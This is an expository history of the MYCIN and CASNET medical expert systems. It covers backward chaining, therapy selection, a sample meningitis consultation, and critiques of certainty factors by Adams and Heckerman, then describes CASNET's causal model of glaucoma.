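1. The goal rule requires an organism that needs treatment. Rule 90 can establish this, because an organism needs treatment if it is associated with significant disease.
2. MYCIN has no organisms on record yet, so it asks the doctor whether there are any.
3. For each organism, it then has to find out whether the disease is significant. Five rules bear on this, including Rule 38, which treats an organism from a normally sterile part of the body as probably significant.
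4. Rule 38 requires the site of the culture. No rule can work this out, so MYCIN asks the doctor.

Two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT, did this work. MONITOR checked a rule's conditions one at a time. When it lacked a fact, it called FINDOUT, which retrieved all the rules that could supply the fact and passed them back to MONITOR. These rules had conditions of their own, so the two procedures kept calling each other until they reached facts that the doctor could supply. If a condition was false, MONITOR dropped the rule, and the doctor did not have to answer questions about its remaining conditions.

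To settle a condition such as "the organism is *E. coli*", FINDOUT tried to identify the organism rather than test only for *E. coli*. It tried every rule on the subject unless one gave an answer with certainty. Davis and colleagues accepted that this sometimes produced unnecessary work, but it kept the questions on each subject together and suited doctors' cautious habit of weighing all the evidence. The work was also manageable with 200 rules, since no goal had more than about 30 relevant rules.

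A simple backward-chaining program would never stop if A helped to establish B, B helped to establish C, and C helped to establish A. MYCIN avoided such loops by ignoring any rule that required a fact it was already trying to find. The group deliberately allowed some exceptions. One specialist asked about a particular kind of skin damage only if he already suspected the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, and finding the damage made him suspect *Pseudomonas* even more. Rule 40 therefore has *Pseudomonas* in both its conditions and its conclusion. MYCIN tried such rules only after it had tried the others.

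### Cultures, organisms and questions

A patient may have several cultures, each containing several organisms, so MYCIN had to record which organism came from where. It arranged them in what Shortliffe calls a context tree:

- Patient
  - Culture 1, from the blood
    - Organism 1
      - Drug given against organism 1
  - Culture 2, from the throat
    - Organism 2

MYCIN used Rule 124, for instance, to conclude that a streptococcus from a throat culture was probably not group D. To apply this rule to organism 2, the program had to look one level up the tree for the site, which was recorded under the culture. Each item could be attached to only one branch, so a doctor who had given one drug against two organisms had to describe the drug twice.

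MYCIN asked the doctor directly for facts that a laboratory can supply, such as the identity of an organism, and used its rules only if the doctor typed UNKNOWN. For facts that even a doctor has to infer, such as whether an organism came from contamination of the sample, it tried the rules before asking. If neither the rules nor the doctor could establish whether a condition was true, MYCIN ignored the rule that needed it. Later versions first looked for a chain of rules that would establish the fact with certainty from information already on record, which saved the doctor some needless questions. A doctor who was unsure of an answer could add a number to it, so "clumps (6)" meant that the organism probably grew in clumps.

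Under strict backward chaining, the order of MYCIN's questions depended on the arbitrary order of its rules. Doctors were annoyed when basic questions did not come first, so the group made MYCIN ask a few standard questions, such as the site and date of a culture, as soon as it added an item to the tree.

*The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* lists 21 ways in which MYCIN departed from a pure rule-based system, including the context tree and the standard questions. Many of these departures had more to do with making the program bearable for doctors than with logic. Allen Newell, who probably brought production rules into AI, still calls MYCIN a pure rule-based system in his *Foreword* to Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, where he contrasts it with DENDRAL.

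### Choosing a small set of drugs

Giving the best drug for each of four possible organisms may require four drugs, but doctors rarely want to give more than two because of side effects, interactions and cost. Shortliffe's original procedure used figures on how often each kind of bacterium at Stanford Hospital was sensitive to each drug. For *Pseudomonas*, the figure was 96 percent for gentamicin and two other drugs, and 65 percent for carbenicillin. Since the top three tied, MYCIN chose gentamicin, which the specialists ranked higher for other reasons. But as the group patched the procedure to handle special cases, it lost track of how each change would affect the advice, and the program could not explain its choices.

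Clancey describes the replacement in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*:

1. For each organism, the program sorts the possible drugs into first, second and third choices. It takes account of laboratory tests, toxicity, the drugs the patient is already taking and the need to save some drugs for more serious diseases.
2. It then proposes combinations in a fixed order: one first-choice drug, two first-choice drugs, one first and one second choice, one first and one third choice, and so on.
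3. It rejects a proposal that misses any of the most likely organisms or contains two drugs of the same class. It also rejects one that is unsuitable for the patient because of an allergy, age or pregnancy.
4. The first proposal to pass becomes the recommendation. The program calculates the doses and adjusts them if the patient's kidneys are failing.

The fixed order made the procedure easy to explain, since one recommendation counted as better than another if it came earlier in the list. But the order was a medical judgment. For example, two first-choice drugs came before a single second-choice drug, and a doctor who worried more about side effects might prefer the single drug.

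The program also recorded why it had kept or rejected each drug. When a user asked why it had not suggested penicillin for a staphylococcus, it replied that the organism was not definitely sensitive to penicillin and that better drugs were available.

### A consultation about meningitis

*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a June 1978 session about a real patient. He had been ill at Stanford the year before, and MYCIN was not used in his treatment.

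The program began by asking for the patient's name, age, sex and race. He was 34, and when the user typed "MAEL" for his sex, MYCIN corrected it. It then asked about cultures. The laboratory was still working on a sample of fluid from around his brain and spinal cord, and had seen no bacteria in it under the microscope. He had been taking cephalothin for a week. The user reported headaches or similar symptoms and abnormal neurological signs, so MYCIN associated the culture with meningitis. Further answers established that his defenses against infection were weak, his white blood cell count was low and the fluid contained very little glucose.

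Question 35 was whether the patient had caught the meningitis in the hospital. Instead of answering, the user typed WHY. MYCIN displayed the purpose of the question, which was to determine which unseen organisms might be causing the infection, and the rule it was using. Five of the rule's conditions already held: the infection was meningitis, it was bacterial, the stain had shown no organisms, the patient had not had brain surgery, and he was more than ten days old. If he had also caught the infection in the hospital, there would be evidence for *E. coli* (0.75), *Klebsiella* (0.5) and two other bacteria.

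The user then typed HOW and the number of one of these conditions to find out how MYCIN had established that the infection was bacterial. MYCIN listed seven rules and the strength of the evidence from each. The user typed HOW again to ask about the man's age, and MYCIN showed that the user had entered it as 34 in answer to question 2. The user then answered yes to question 35.

Question 39 was whether the man had burns. The user typed WHY, and MYCIN replied that serious burns would be evidence for *Pseudomonas* (0.5). A second WHY moved one step up the chain of reasoning. MYCIN displayed the goal rule and explained that it needed to identify the possible organisms to choose the treatment, which was the purpose of the whole consultation.

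The user answered yes again, and MYCIN listed four bacteria that the treatment should cover: *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas*, *Klebsiella* and the pneumococcus. It had inferred all four from the man's circumstances, without a positive culture. It then asked about allergies, kidney trouble and weight. He had no allergies or kidney trouble and weighed 70 kilograms. After 43 questions, it recommended two drugs by vein:

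- Ampicillin, 3.5 grams every four hours, based on 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.
- Gentamicin, 119 milligrams every eight hours, based on 1.7 milligrams per kilogram. MYCIN also suggested considering a small daily dose into the spinal fluid.

MYCIN warned the doctor not to mix the drugs in one bottle, because ampicillin can inactivate gentamicin. The recommendation did not include cephalothin, which MYCIN's rules excluded for meningitis. MYCIN rated a drug by its lowest rank for any organism it covered, so ampicillin was a first choice and gentamicin, which ranked third for *Klebsiella*, was a third choice. A first choice with a third choice is the fourth kind of combination in Clancey's list, so the program had presumably found nothing acceptable among the first three kinds. When the user asked for an alternative without ampicillin, MYCIN offered gentamicin with penicillin and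 rated it equally good.

### What the explanations left out

Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) argue in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* that explanations make a program more credible and let nonspecialists learn from it. MYCIN's WHY and HOW replies explained much more than the percentages given by the Bayesian programs. A doctor who disagreed with MYCIN's advice could find the rule responsible.

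But the rule itself often came without a reason. One rule advised against giving tetracycline to young children without mentioning the drug's effect on developing bones and teeth. A doctor who did not already know this could see that MYCIN had used the rule but could not judge whether it was sound. The group later added short justifications and references to the medical literature to some rules. These helped readers, but the program still could not reason about the causes involved. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that rules linking findings to diseases rest on deeper models of disease, and that a program needs these models to support its rules.

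Clancey met the same problem when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach students and was running by early 1979. The group had expected that such a tutor could teach the contents of any knowledge base of this type, but they came to think it could not, because teaching requires more knowledge than giving advice.

### Editing the rules and reusing the inference engine

Separating the knowledge base from the inference engine made it easy to add rules. For each kind of fact, MYCIN kept a list of the rules that could establish it. A new rule went onto the right list automatically, so nobody had to specify how it connected with the other rules, and FINDOUT would use it in the next consultation.

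Usually a specialist stated a rule in English and a programmer translated it into LISP. Randall Davis also wrote a program, TEIRESIAS, that let specialists enter rules themselves. This worked best just after MYCIN had made a mistake with a patient, because the new rule had to apply to that patient and the program could check each condition against the case. Because a correction for one patient can spoil the advice for another, the group saved the answers from earlier consultations and ran each new version of MYCIN on them to look for unexpected changes.

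The separation was incomplete. Specialists often found backward chaining confusing at first, and the order of a rule's conditions affected which questions the doctor saw. The procedure for proposing drugs remained ordinary program code. Even so, van Melle reports that some specialists thought writing rules had made their decisions more consistent.

The separation also let the inference engine work with other knowledge. In 1975 the rules took up only about 8K of the program's 130K of memory, although some of the rest held a dictionary and information about drugs. Van Melle developed a version without the medical knowledge, called EMYCIN, for "essential MYCIN". Someone building a new consultation program supplied the objects, their attributes and the rules, and EMYCIN provided the backward chaining, certainty factors and explanations, according to *The Emycin Manual* by van Melle, Scott and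 colleagues. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes the change as a shift of attention from the users of expert systems to their builders. The group wanted to build new systems faster and believed that it had succeeded.

In *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs*, van Melle (1979) reports that EMYCIN had been used to build programs in several areas of medicine and one in engineering. The engineering program is better evidence than the medical ones that the inference engine did not depend on medicine. But EMYCIN suited only programs that question a user and then give advice. It also kept the context tree, which still had no single place for a drug given against two organisms.

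## What did MYCIN's certainty factors mean, and were they sound?

Cohen and Axline seldom stated a rule as a certainty. They said a finding "suggests" an organism or "lends credence to" it, so MYCIN needed a way to store and add up partial support. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a 1984 chapter by MYCIN's builders, the group first planned to attach probabilities to the rules and combine them with Bayes' theorem. By 1975 Shortliffe and Buchanan had replaced that plan with certainty factors.

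### Why not probabilities?

For most infections, nobody had collected the figures needed to apply Bayes' theorem. Statistical programs such as Warner's needed fewer figures because they assumed that each patient had only one disease and that findings were conditionally independent. David Heckerman, who analyzed certainty factors at Stanford in the 1980s, explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model* (2016) that Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted to avoid these assumptions, which were often wrong in practice.

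MYCIN's designers wanted to ask a specialist for only one number per rule. A certainty factor measures only how far the evidence should move a doctor's belief. A specialist who gives a probability of 0.6 that an organism is *Bacteroides* must also accept a probability of 0.4 that it is something else, but a certainty factor of 0.6 does not imply this.

Two professors on Shortliffe's thesis committee, Patrick Suppes and Byron Brown, urged him to give the numbers a formal meaning instead of inventing convenient ways to combine them. After months of reading in statistics and the philosophy of science, he and Buchanan defined certainty factors in terms of probability after all. In slightly simplified form, the certainty factor of a hypothesis H given evidence E is:

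- if E makes H more likely: CF = ( P(H | E) − P(H) ) ÷ ( 1 − P(H) )
- if E makes H less likely: CF = ( P(H | E) − P(H) ) ÷ P(H)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a finding raises the probability of an infection from 0.2 to 0.6. The doubt falls by half, from 0.8 to 0.4, so the certainty factor is 0.5. If another finding lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.05, it removes three-quarters of the belief, so its certainty factor is −0.75. A factor of 1 means that the evidence proves the hypothesis, −1 that it disproves it, and 0 that it makes no difference.

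### What the specialists' numbers contained

In practice, a few of the specialists' numbers came from published statistics, such as those on which bacteria cause meningitis at different ages. Most also allowed for the harm of missing an organism. In the consultation about the 34-year-old man, for example, the factor linking serious burns to *Pseudomonas* was 0.5. Other bacteria infect burns too, but the specialists gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A number could also reflect doubt about the rule itself. A factor of 0.2 might mean that the evidence definitely gave the conclusion a little support, or that the specialist was only slightly confident that it gave any.

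The group's questions to the specialists added to the confusion. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman 2013, first published in 1986) gives "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?" as a typical question. A doctor would naturally answer with the probability of H after seeing the evidence, not the change in that probability. Shortliffe and Buchanan had noticed that the two are almost equal when the prior probability is very small. If a finding raises a probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the certainty factor is 0.495. But if it raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.75, the certainty factor is only 0.5, and a doctor who answers 0.75 has counted the prior belief as if it were new evidence.

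MYCIN's builders could reasonably assume a small prior probability for each possible organism, since there were many candidates. But they used the same scheme for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 0.5. Horvitz and Heckerman (2014), in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that MYCIN's specialists supplied one quantity, which the program combined as if it were another.

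### Combining the numbers

In the form that MYCIN used from about 1977, a hypothesis with certainty factors x and y from two rules received a combined factor as follows:

- Both positive: x + y − xy. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.8.
- Both negative: x + y + xy. Factors of −0.6 and −0.5 give −0.8.
- One of each: (x + y) ÷ (1 − the smaller of the two sizes, ignoring signs).

When a rule's condition was itself uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the rule's certainty factor by that of the condition. If the evidence was against the condition, the rule had no effect. For a rule with several conditions, the program used the factor of the least certain one. Rule 36, for example, gives *Bacteroides* a certainty factor of 0.6 if three conditions hold. If a doctor is sure of two of them but gives the third a factor of 0.8, the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

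Heckerman illustrates the arithmetic with a non-medical example. Someone likes parties, which is evidence that he is an extrovert, with a certainty factor of 0.8. He also likes backpacking alone, which is evidence against it, with a factor of −0.5. Being an extrovert is in turn evidence that a person does some kind of social work, with a factor of 0.4.

1. The two findings combine to (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 for "extrovert".
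2. The chained rule then gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for "does social work".

Before 1977 MYCIN subtracted the total evidence against a hypothesis from the total evidence for it, which would have given 0.3 in the first step. Van Melle changed this because one opposing rule could cancel any number of supporting ones. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring an organism to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199. MYCIN would drop the organism because it treated anything up to 0.2 as not established, mainly to avoid asking questions about very weak possibilities. Under the new formula the same evidence gives more than 0.99.

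Another oddity was that many weak rules could add up to near certainty. Ten rules of 0.3, for example, give 0.97. The result could also depend on how the rules were written. If any of three findings supports a conclusion at 0.5, and all three are present, one rule containing "or" gives 0.5, while three separate rules give 0.875. MYCIN did not allow "or" as a rule's main connective, so its specialists usually had to write separate rules.

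### Adams on the hidden assumptions

A year after Shortliffe and Buchanan's article, Adams (1976) showed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that much of their supposed alternative to probability followed from ordinary probability theory under strong assumptions. For example, the formula for combining two supporting findings follows from Bayes' theorem if the findings are independent both among patients without the disease and among patients in general. The formula for two opposing findings requires independence among patients with the disease and among patients in general. Statistical programs usually needed only independence within each disease.

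Assuming independence among patients in general severely limits which certainty factors can occur together. Suppose one patient in 11 has a disease, and a finding has a certainty factor of 0.7 for it. That finding multiplies the probability by eight, from 1/11 to 8/11. If a second finding had the same strength and was independent of the first both among patients with the disease and among patients in general, it would multiply the probability by eight again, to 64/11, which is impossible. Under these conditions, the second finding's certainty factor can be no higher than about 0.04. But a specialist could still give both findings 0.7, and MYCIN would have combined them to 0.91.

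Adams also found that certainty factors could rank hypotheses in the wrong order. If evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8, the first is still more likely. But its certainty factor is 0.5 and the second's is 0.75, so ranking by certainty factor puts the second higher. This fault is serious because MYCIN used certainty factors to decide which organisms to treat, although it disappears if all the prior probabilities are equal.

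Multiplying certainty factors along a chain of rules was no better justified. Adams could justify multiplying ordinary probabilities this way only when everyone with the final condition also has the intermediate one, and everyone with the intermediate one has the finding. Even then, MYCIN's multiplication of certainty factors did not follow. Adams thought the program avoided problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and warned that the scheme would do worse in many other fields.

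### Does the order of the evidence matter?

Heckerman found a different fault in the 1975 definition. Take a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.4, a finding with a certainty factor of +0.7 and another with −0.5. The definition gives the following results:

| | After the first finding | After both |
|---|---|---|
| +0.7 first, then −0.5 | 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.82 | 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41 |
| −0.5 first, then +0.7 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76 |

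Both rows have the same patient and findings, but the final probability is 41 percent in one and 76 percent in the other. The definition measures positive evidence as a fraction of the probability's distance to 1 and negative evidence as a fraction of its distance to 0, and each finding changes both distances for the next.

MYCIN's advice did not depend on the order of the evidence, as Shortliffe and Buchanan had required. Its combination formulas give (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 in either order. But the formulas don't follow from the definition that was supposed to explain them. Shortliffe and Buchanan had called them approximations, but that left nobody able to say exactly what a combined factor of 0.4 meant.

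### Heckerman's repair

Heckerman kept Shortliffe and Buchanan's requirements for combining evidence and looked for a definition that would satisfy them. He used odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so that a probability of 0.4 has odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 2/3. In this form, Bayes' theorem says that the odds after a finding equal the odds before it multiplied by the finding's likelihood ratio, the measure that Collen's group had used in California. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

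log odds after = log odds before + log of the likelihood ratio

A sum is the same in any order. The last term is the "weight of evidence" that Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones used in their indigestion program. The philosopher Charles Peirce had proposed it in 1878, and several people rediscovered it, including Alan Turing. Heckerman proved that any certainty factor that meets the requirements and depends only on the probabilities before and after the evidence must be a version of this quantity, squeezed into the range from -1 to 1. There are infinitely many ways to do the squeezing. One of them reproduces MYCIN's formulas for combining two findings exactly. If L is the likelihood ratio:

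- if L is at least 1: CF = (L − 1) ÷ L
- if L is less than 1: CF = L − 1

A certainty factor of +0.7 then stands for a likelihood ratio of about 3.33, and −0.5 for a ratio of 0.5. Starting from a probability of 0.4, the natural logarithms of the starting odds and the two ratios add up to −0.41 + 1.20 − 0.69 ≈ 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 53 percent, whichever piece of evidence comes first. Van Melle changed the formula for mixed evidence to stop MYCIN from dropping organisms, and under this reading his change also made the formula consistent with Bayes' theorem, which the earlier subtraction was not.

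This repair did not extend to chained rules. MYCIN ignored a rule when the evidence was against its condition. Suppose extroverts are more likely than other people to do social work, and all we know about a man is that he likes to backpack alone, which is evidence that he is not an extrovert. This should lower our belief that he does social work, but MYCIN's formula leaves it unchanged. Heckerman's version gives −0.2, assuming that not being an extrovert has a factor of −0.4 for doing social work. This calculation needs a second number for every rule, for when its condition is false, and Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted only one.

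The repair also requires findings to be conditionally independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The second condition is extremely hard to satisfy, because "not *E. coli*" covers every other bacterium the patient might have, and two findings that are independent for each of those bacteria will usually be related when the bacteria are grouped together. Warner's program needed independence only within each disease. Shortliffe and Buchanan designed certainty factors to avoid the assumptions of the simple Bayesian programs, but certainty factors could rest on stronger assumptions.

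They did have one advantage over those programs. A builder could, for example, write rules linking each of two signs to inflammation, and another linking inflammation to appendicitis. However many signs pointed to inflammation, their combined support for appendicitis could never exceed the strength of that last rule. This would limit the double counting that troubled the Leeds program, but only if the builder recognized that the signs had a common cause and wrote the rules accordingly.

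### Can rules be added one at a time?

MYCIN's builders regarded each rule as a separate piece of knowledge that a specialist could add or change without touching the others. Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, first published in 1988, argue that this claim combines two ideas, that the program still runs after somebody adds a rule and that the existing rules remain correct. The first was true of MYCIN. The second holds for rules without exceptions, such as "if two lines are parallel, they never meet", which stays true whatever else one learns about the lines. But it rarely holds for uncertain rules, because the strength of a piece of evidence usually depends on what else is known.

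Their example uses three urns. One contains equal numbers of black and white balls, another only white, and the third only black. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws balls from it, putting each one back. The problem is to assign a certainty factor to the rule "if the ball is black, conclude that this is the mixed urn."

- If the black ball comes first, the probability of the mixed urn stays at one-third, so the factor should be 0.
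- If a white ball came before it, the black ball proves that this is the mixed urn, so the factor should be 1.

No single number is right for both. The draws are independent if we know which urn they come from, but not if we know only that it is one of the other two. The same problem can arise whenever there are three or more possibilities and only one can be true, and MYCIN had to identify an organism from a long list of bacteria.

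A finding with two possible causes creates another difficulty. Suppose a burglar alarm can also go off in an earthquake. A man whose neighbor reports the alarm should suspect a burglary, but much less so once he hears of an earthquake on the radio. The rule that an alarm suggests burglary is then too strong. Adding a rule that an earthquake is evidence against burglary fixes this case but gives the wrong answer when the alarm hasn't sounded, because an earthquake alone doesn't make a burglary less likely. To handle every case accurately, MYCIN's kind of rule system needs a separate rule for each combination of reports, and the number of combinations doubles with each new report. The same problem arises in medicine when heart failure explains a shadow on a chest X-ray that had suggested pneumonia.

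Clancey reached a similar conclusion within the MYCIN group in March 1976, by writing three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. He assigned certainty factors for rain of 0.1 to a forecast of a 20 percent chance of rain, 0.1 to a cloudy sky, and −0.9 to summer. Each seemed reasonable to him by itself. When all three conditions were true, the formula then in use gave −0.71, but he would have said 0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain mean much more in a dry summer than in winter. He wrote that he had wrongly assumed that "because a rule looks like a discrete object it is necessarily modular".

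Shortliffe had already warned against this mistake in his thesis. He required rule writers to put related findings into a single rule and to check each new rule against the existing ones. Following that advice strictly removes much of the convenience of adding rules one at a time. Messages the group exchanged in early 1976 show that this was a practical problem. Jan Aikins asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the program's advice worse. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, thought the doctor could, because Yu had set guidelines for choosing the numbers. But he thought it likely that an outsider's new rule about blood infections "could cause the system to malfunction". Heckerman and Horvitz note that Buchanan and Shortliffe later conceded that many of MYCIN's rules were not independent in this sense.

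### How well did the builders answer their critics?

The builders accepted most of the theoretical criticism. Shortliffe had made several of Adams's points in an internal memo in January 1976, before Adams's article appeared. He outlined five alternative schemes and favored one that included prior probabilities. The group never adopted it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was already giving good advice. Some members also preferred to ask specialists for only one number per rule, even though a scheme that required two or more would have been sounder.

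The fact that specialists could supply the numbers does not show that the numbers were good. Heckerman notes that doctors find it easier to judge how often a disease causes a symptom than how strongly a symptom points to a disease. The first judgment also depends less on how common the disease is in a particular place. MYCIN's rules mostly ran from symptom to disease, so specialists had to make the harder judgment. He suggested asking them instead how probable a hypothesis would be after a finding if its probability beforehand were one-half. Under one version of his definition, an answer of 0.8 converts to a certainty factor of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. This method would have kept one number per rule and made its meaning clear.

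The builders' better argument was that the exact numbers hardly mattered. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper ran MYCIN on ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. For example, the only positive values were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 with five intervals, and 0.5 and 1 with two.

| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
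|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 2 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives several reasons for this stability. Chains of rules were short, so the program seldom multiplied many uncertain numbers. Often only one rule supported a conclusion, so there was nothing to combine. A single drug may work against many kinds of bacteria, so the treatment could stay the same when the list of organisms changed.

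The test is good evidence that MYCIN's treatment advice didn't depend on small differences between certainty factors, at least for meningitis. It also suggests that the group had worried too much in 1976 about whether a rule deserved 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15. But it doesn't address Adams's or Heckerman's criticism, because every run used the same formulas for combining evidence. If two rules counted the same inflammation twice, they would still do so after rounding. A test of that criticism would have compared MYCIN's formulas, on the same cases, with a method that accounted for related findings.

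The results also depended on the task. On the coarsest scale, nine of the ten lists of organisms changed but only three of the treatments did, so a program for naming the organism would have been much less stable than one for choosing a drug. MYCIN's builders agreed that they would have had reason to doubt the scheme if the program had needed to pick a single best diagnosis. This mattered because certainty factors spread well beyond infections, to problems where a broad-spectrum antibiotic could not make up for errors. EMYCIN carried them to other fields first, and they then became the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems.

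Shortliffe eventually joined the critics. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, set out the scheme's theoretical and practical limits and recommended belief networks (also called Bayesian networks) as a promising way to build expert systems.

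## How did CASNET and INTERNIST-1 represent disease?

MYCIN's rules led straight from a patient's findings to the likely organisms, with little of the biology in between. Most of CASNET's reasoning depended instead on a model of how glaucoma damages the eye, made up of internal states linked by cause and effect. CASNET did also contain rules, and writers often group it with MYCIN as a rule-based expert system. INTERNIST-1, the Pittsburgh program for general internal medicine, began with a causal model too, but its builders soon gave that up and described each disease by a list of findings with numbers attached.

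The Rutgers group wanted a causal model partly because doctors were uneasy with programs that relied strictly on formal mathematics. Kulikowski called such programs a "black box" because they turned the findings into a score and ranked the diagnoses by that score alone. Kulikowski and Weiss (1982) wrote in *Representation of Expert Knowledge for Consultation* that if a program copied one specialist's reasoning, other doctors might not want to follow his logic. The group hoped to avoid both problems by describing the disease itself in terms that doctors already used.

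### Why the Rutgers group chose glaucoma

A healthy eye constantly produces a clear fluid, which drains through the angle between the iris and the cornea. If the fluid drains too slowly, the pressure inside the eye rises and can damage the optic nerve. A doctor may then see that the cup, a hollow in the optic disc, has grown, and the patient loses part of his field of vision. In open-angle glaucoma the fluid drains poorly even though the angle looks clear, while in angle-closure glaucoma the iris blocks the angle.

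The group had already made small models of thyroid disease and diabetes when it began working with Aran Safir of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York. Glaucoma suited a causal model better than either disease. Researchers had fairly satisfactory causal explanations for most of what doctors saw in glaucoma, and doctors often chose a treatment based on the mechanism behind the disease. Glaucoma was almost entirely confined to the eye, a small organ that depended little on the rest of the body, and there were only a few major tests and treatments. Many patients had the disease for years, so the group could also study how to represent change over time.

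Glaucoma was also a leading cause of blindness in the United States, and doctors often missed its subtler signs until the patient had permanently lost sight. It was therefore a sensible choice for CASNET, but it was a favorable test because the eye was well understood. Success with glaucoma could not show that the same method would work for diseases that affect the whole body or have unknown causes.

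### Findings, states, diseases and treatments

CASNET's model had four kinds of element:

- Observations are symptoms, signs and test results, such as pain in the left eye or a pressure reading.
- Internal states are abnormal conditions inside the eye, such as raised pressure, cupping of the optic disc or loss of visual field. Several observations may be evidence for one state.
- Diseases are patterns of states, which the group defined mainly by the causal path that connects them.
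- Treatments belong to groups of related therapies, with information about interactions, side effects and the states and diseases they are good for.

The states formed a network in which each link ran from a cause to an effect and had a weight for how strongly the cause led to the effect, as in "elevated intraocular pressure usually causes cupping of the optic disc". The group found a few levels such as "almost always", "usually" and "sometimes" precise enough, much as MYCIN's builders found when they rounded their certainty factors.

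CASNET used some rules to infer a state from a pattern of observations, with a degree of confidence. For example, if the pressure is above 18 millimeters of mercury and there are adhesions in the angle, the angle has probably closed repeatedly in the past (confidence 0.6 to 0.8). It used other rules to give a preference for a treatment based on the patient's findings. The program used the network to work out, for each patient, how observations led to diseases and how internal states led to treatments. It had no explicit rules for these connections, so it was not purely rule-based.

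The causal network was a kind of semantic network, a form that the MYCIN group had tried for infections and abandoned. Glaucoma had an orderly structure that infections lacked. The Rutgers group also kept the model separate from the program's general decision strategies, so that it could revise the medical knowledge without rewriting those strategies.

### One path from eye pressure to treatment

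Consider a hypothetical 62-year-old man whose right eye has a pressure of 32, well above normal. Suppose that confidence runs from -1 to 1, and that the program marks a state as confirmed above 0.5, denied below -0.5 and undetermined in between. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

1. The pressure reading gives 0.9 for raised pressure, so the program confirms that state.
2. The doctor sees an open angle. This gives -0.9 for a closed angle, which the program denies.
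3. The optic disc has an enlarged cup. This gives 0.7 for cupping, and the program confirms it.
4. Nobody has tested the man's visual field, so field loss is undetermined. But CASNET also passed weights along the causal links, forwards from causes to effects and backwards from effects to causes. Cupping often leads to field loss, so its confirmation makes field loss more likely and gives the doctor a reason to test for it.
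5. The test finds a blind area, which gives 0.8 for field loss. The program has now confirmed every state on the path from raised pressure through cupping to field loss.
6. A table matches this path, together with the denied closed angle, to chronic open-angle glaucoma.

If the test had shown a normal field, the program would have marked the last state on the path as denied. It could then have reported raised pressure and cupping, and predicted that the man was likely to lose part of his visual field later. The same network served for both diagnosis and prognosis, while a program that only assigned patients to diseases would have needed separate knowledge of how each disease progresses.

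Each diagnosis pointed to a list of treatments, ordered from mild to severe disease. A simple list for this man might be weak eye drops, stronger drops, drops with acetazolamide tablets, and surgery. The program used his findings, including any allergies and his occupation, to give each treatment a weight for its chance of success, and it chose the one with the highest weight. It would normally start with weak drops, but severe findings could make it skip the first treatments on the list.

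A patient with several diagnoses could get recommendations from several lists. The program then used a master list to remove redundant treatments, check for drug interactions, and make sure the advice for one eye suited the other.

### What the doctor read

CASNET translated its numbers into words such as "possible", "probable" and "almost definite", and wrote a short account of each eye. Kulikowski and Weiss print its report on an 87-year-old man, a real patient whom the Miami eye specialist Douglas Anderson chose for a symposium in 1976. The man had had pain and blurred vision in his right eye for two days. The pressure was 33 in that eye and 11 in the other, and the angle was completely closed in the right eye but open in the left.

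The program diagnosed angle-closure glaucoma with a possible ciliary block, in which the lens moves forward and helps to close the angle. It reported that the difference between the two eyes suggested a separate cause in one of them, and listed a swollen or dislocated lens, a tumor and inflammation as possibilities. It recommended removing a small piece of the iris and, in the meantime, giving the man weak miotics (drops that narrow the pupil), with acetazolamide if necessary. When the user asked for more information, it displayed two passages from the medical literature that supported this treatment.

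CASNET had listed ciliary block only as a possibility, so it recommended miotics, the usual drops for angle closure. But Anderson pointed out at the symposium that miotics can themselves cause ciliary block glaucoma. The group later added a recommendation to use drops that widen the pupil instead if the patient really has a ciliary block. The correction was easy once someone had noticed the problem, but a causal model does not automatically supply every treatment that follows from the causes it contains.

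### Return visits and rival opinions

Most consultation programs judged a patient's findings at a single point in time. CASNET stored each visit, so it could calculate how fast a measurement was changing and judge whether a treatment was working. Suppose the 62-year-old man comes back after six months of drops with a much larger blind area, even though his pressure, now 20, suggests that the treatment is working. Comparing the two visits shows that he is losing sight faster than expected, and in such cases CASNET was likely to recommend a higher dose. It also reconsidered the diagnosis, since a patient who does not respond to treatment may have a different disease.

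In *A Model-Based Consultation System for the Long-Term Management of Glaucoma*, Weiss, Kulikowski and Safir (1977) list this follow-up as one of the program's main new features. Another was that it included alternative expert opinions on subjects that specialists still debated, whereas a program based on one specialist would have given only his opinion. The Rutgers group hoped that seeing the alternatives together would lead specialists to state and defend their assumptions, which they usually did only in unrecorded panel discussions. The alternatives were more useful to specialists than to other doctors, who might have no good way to choose between them.

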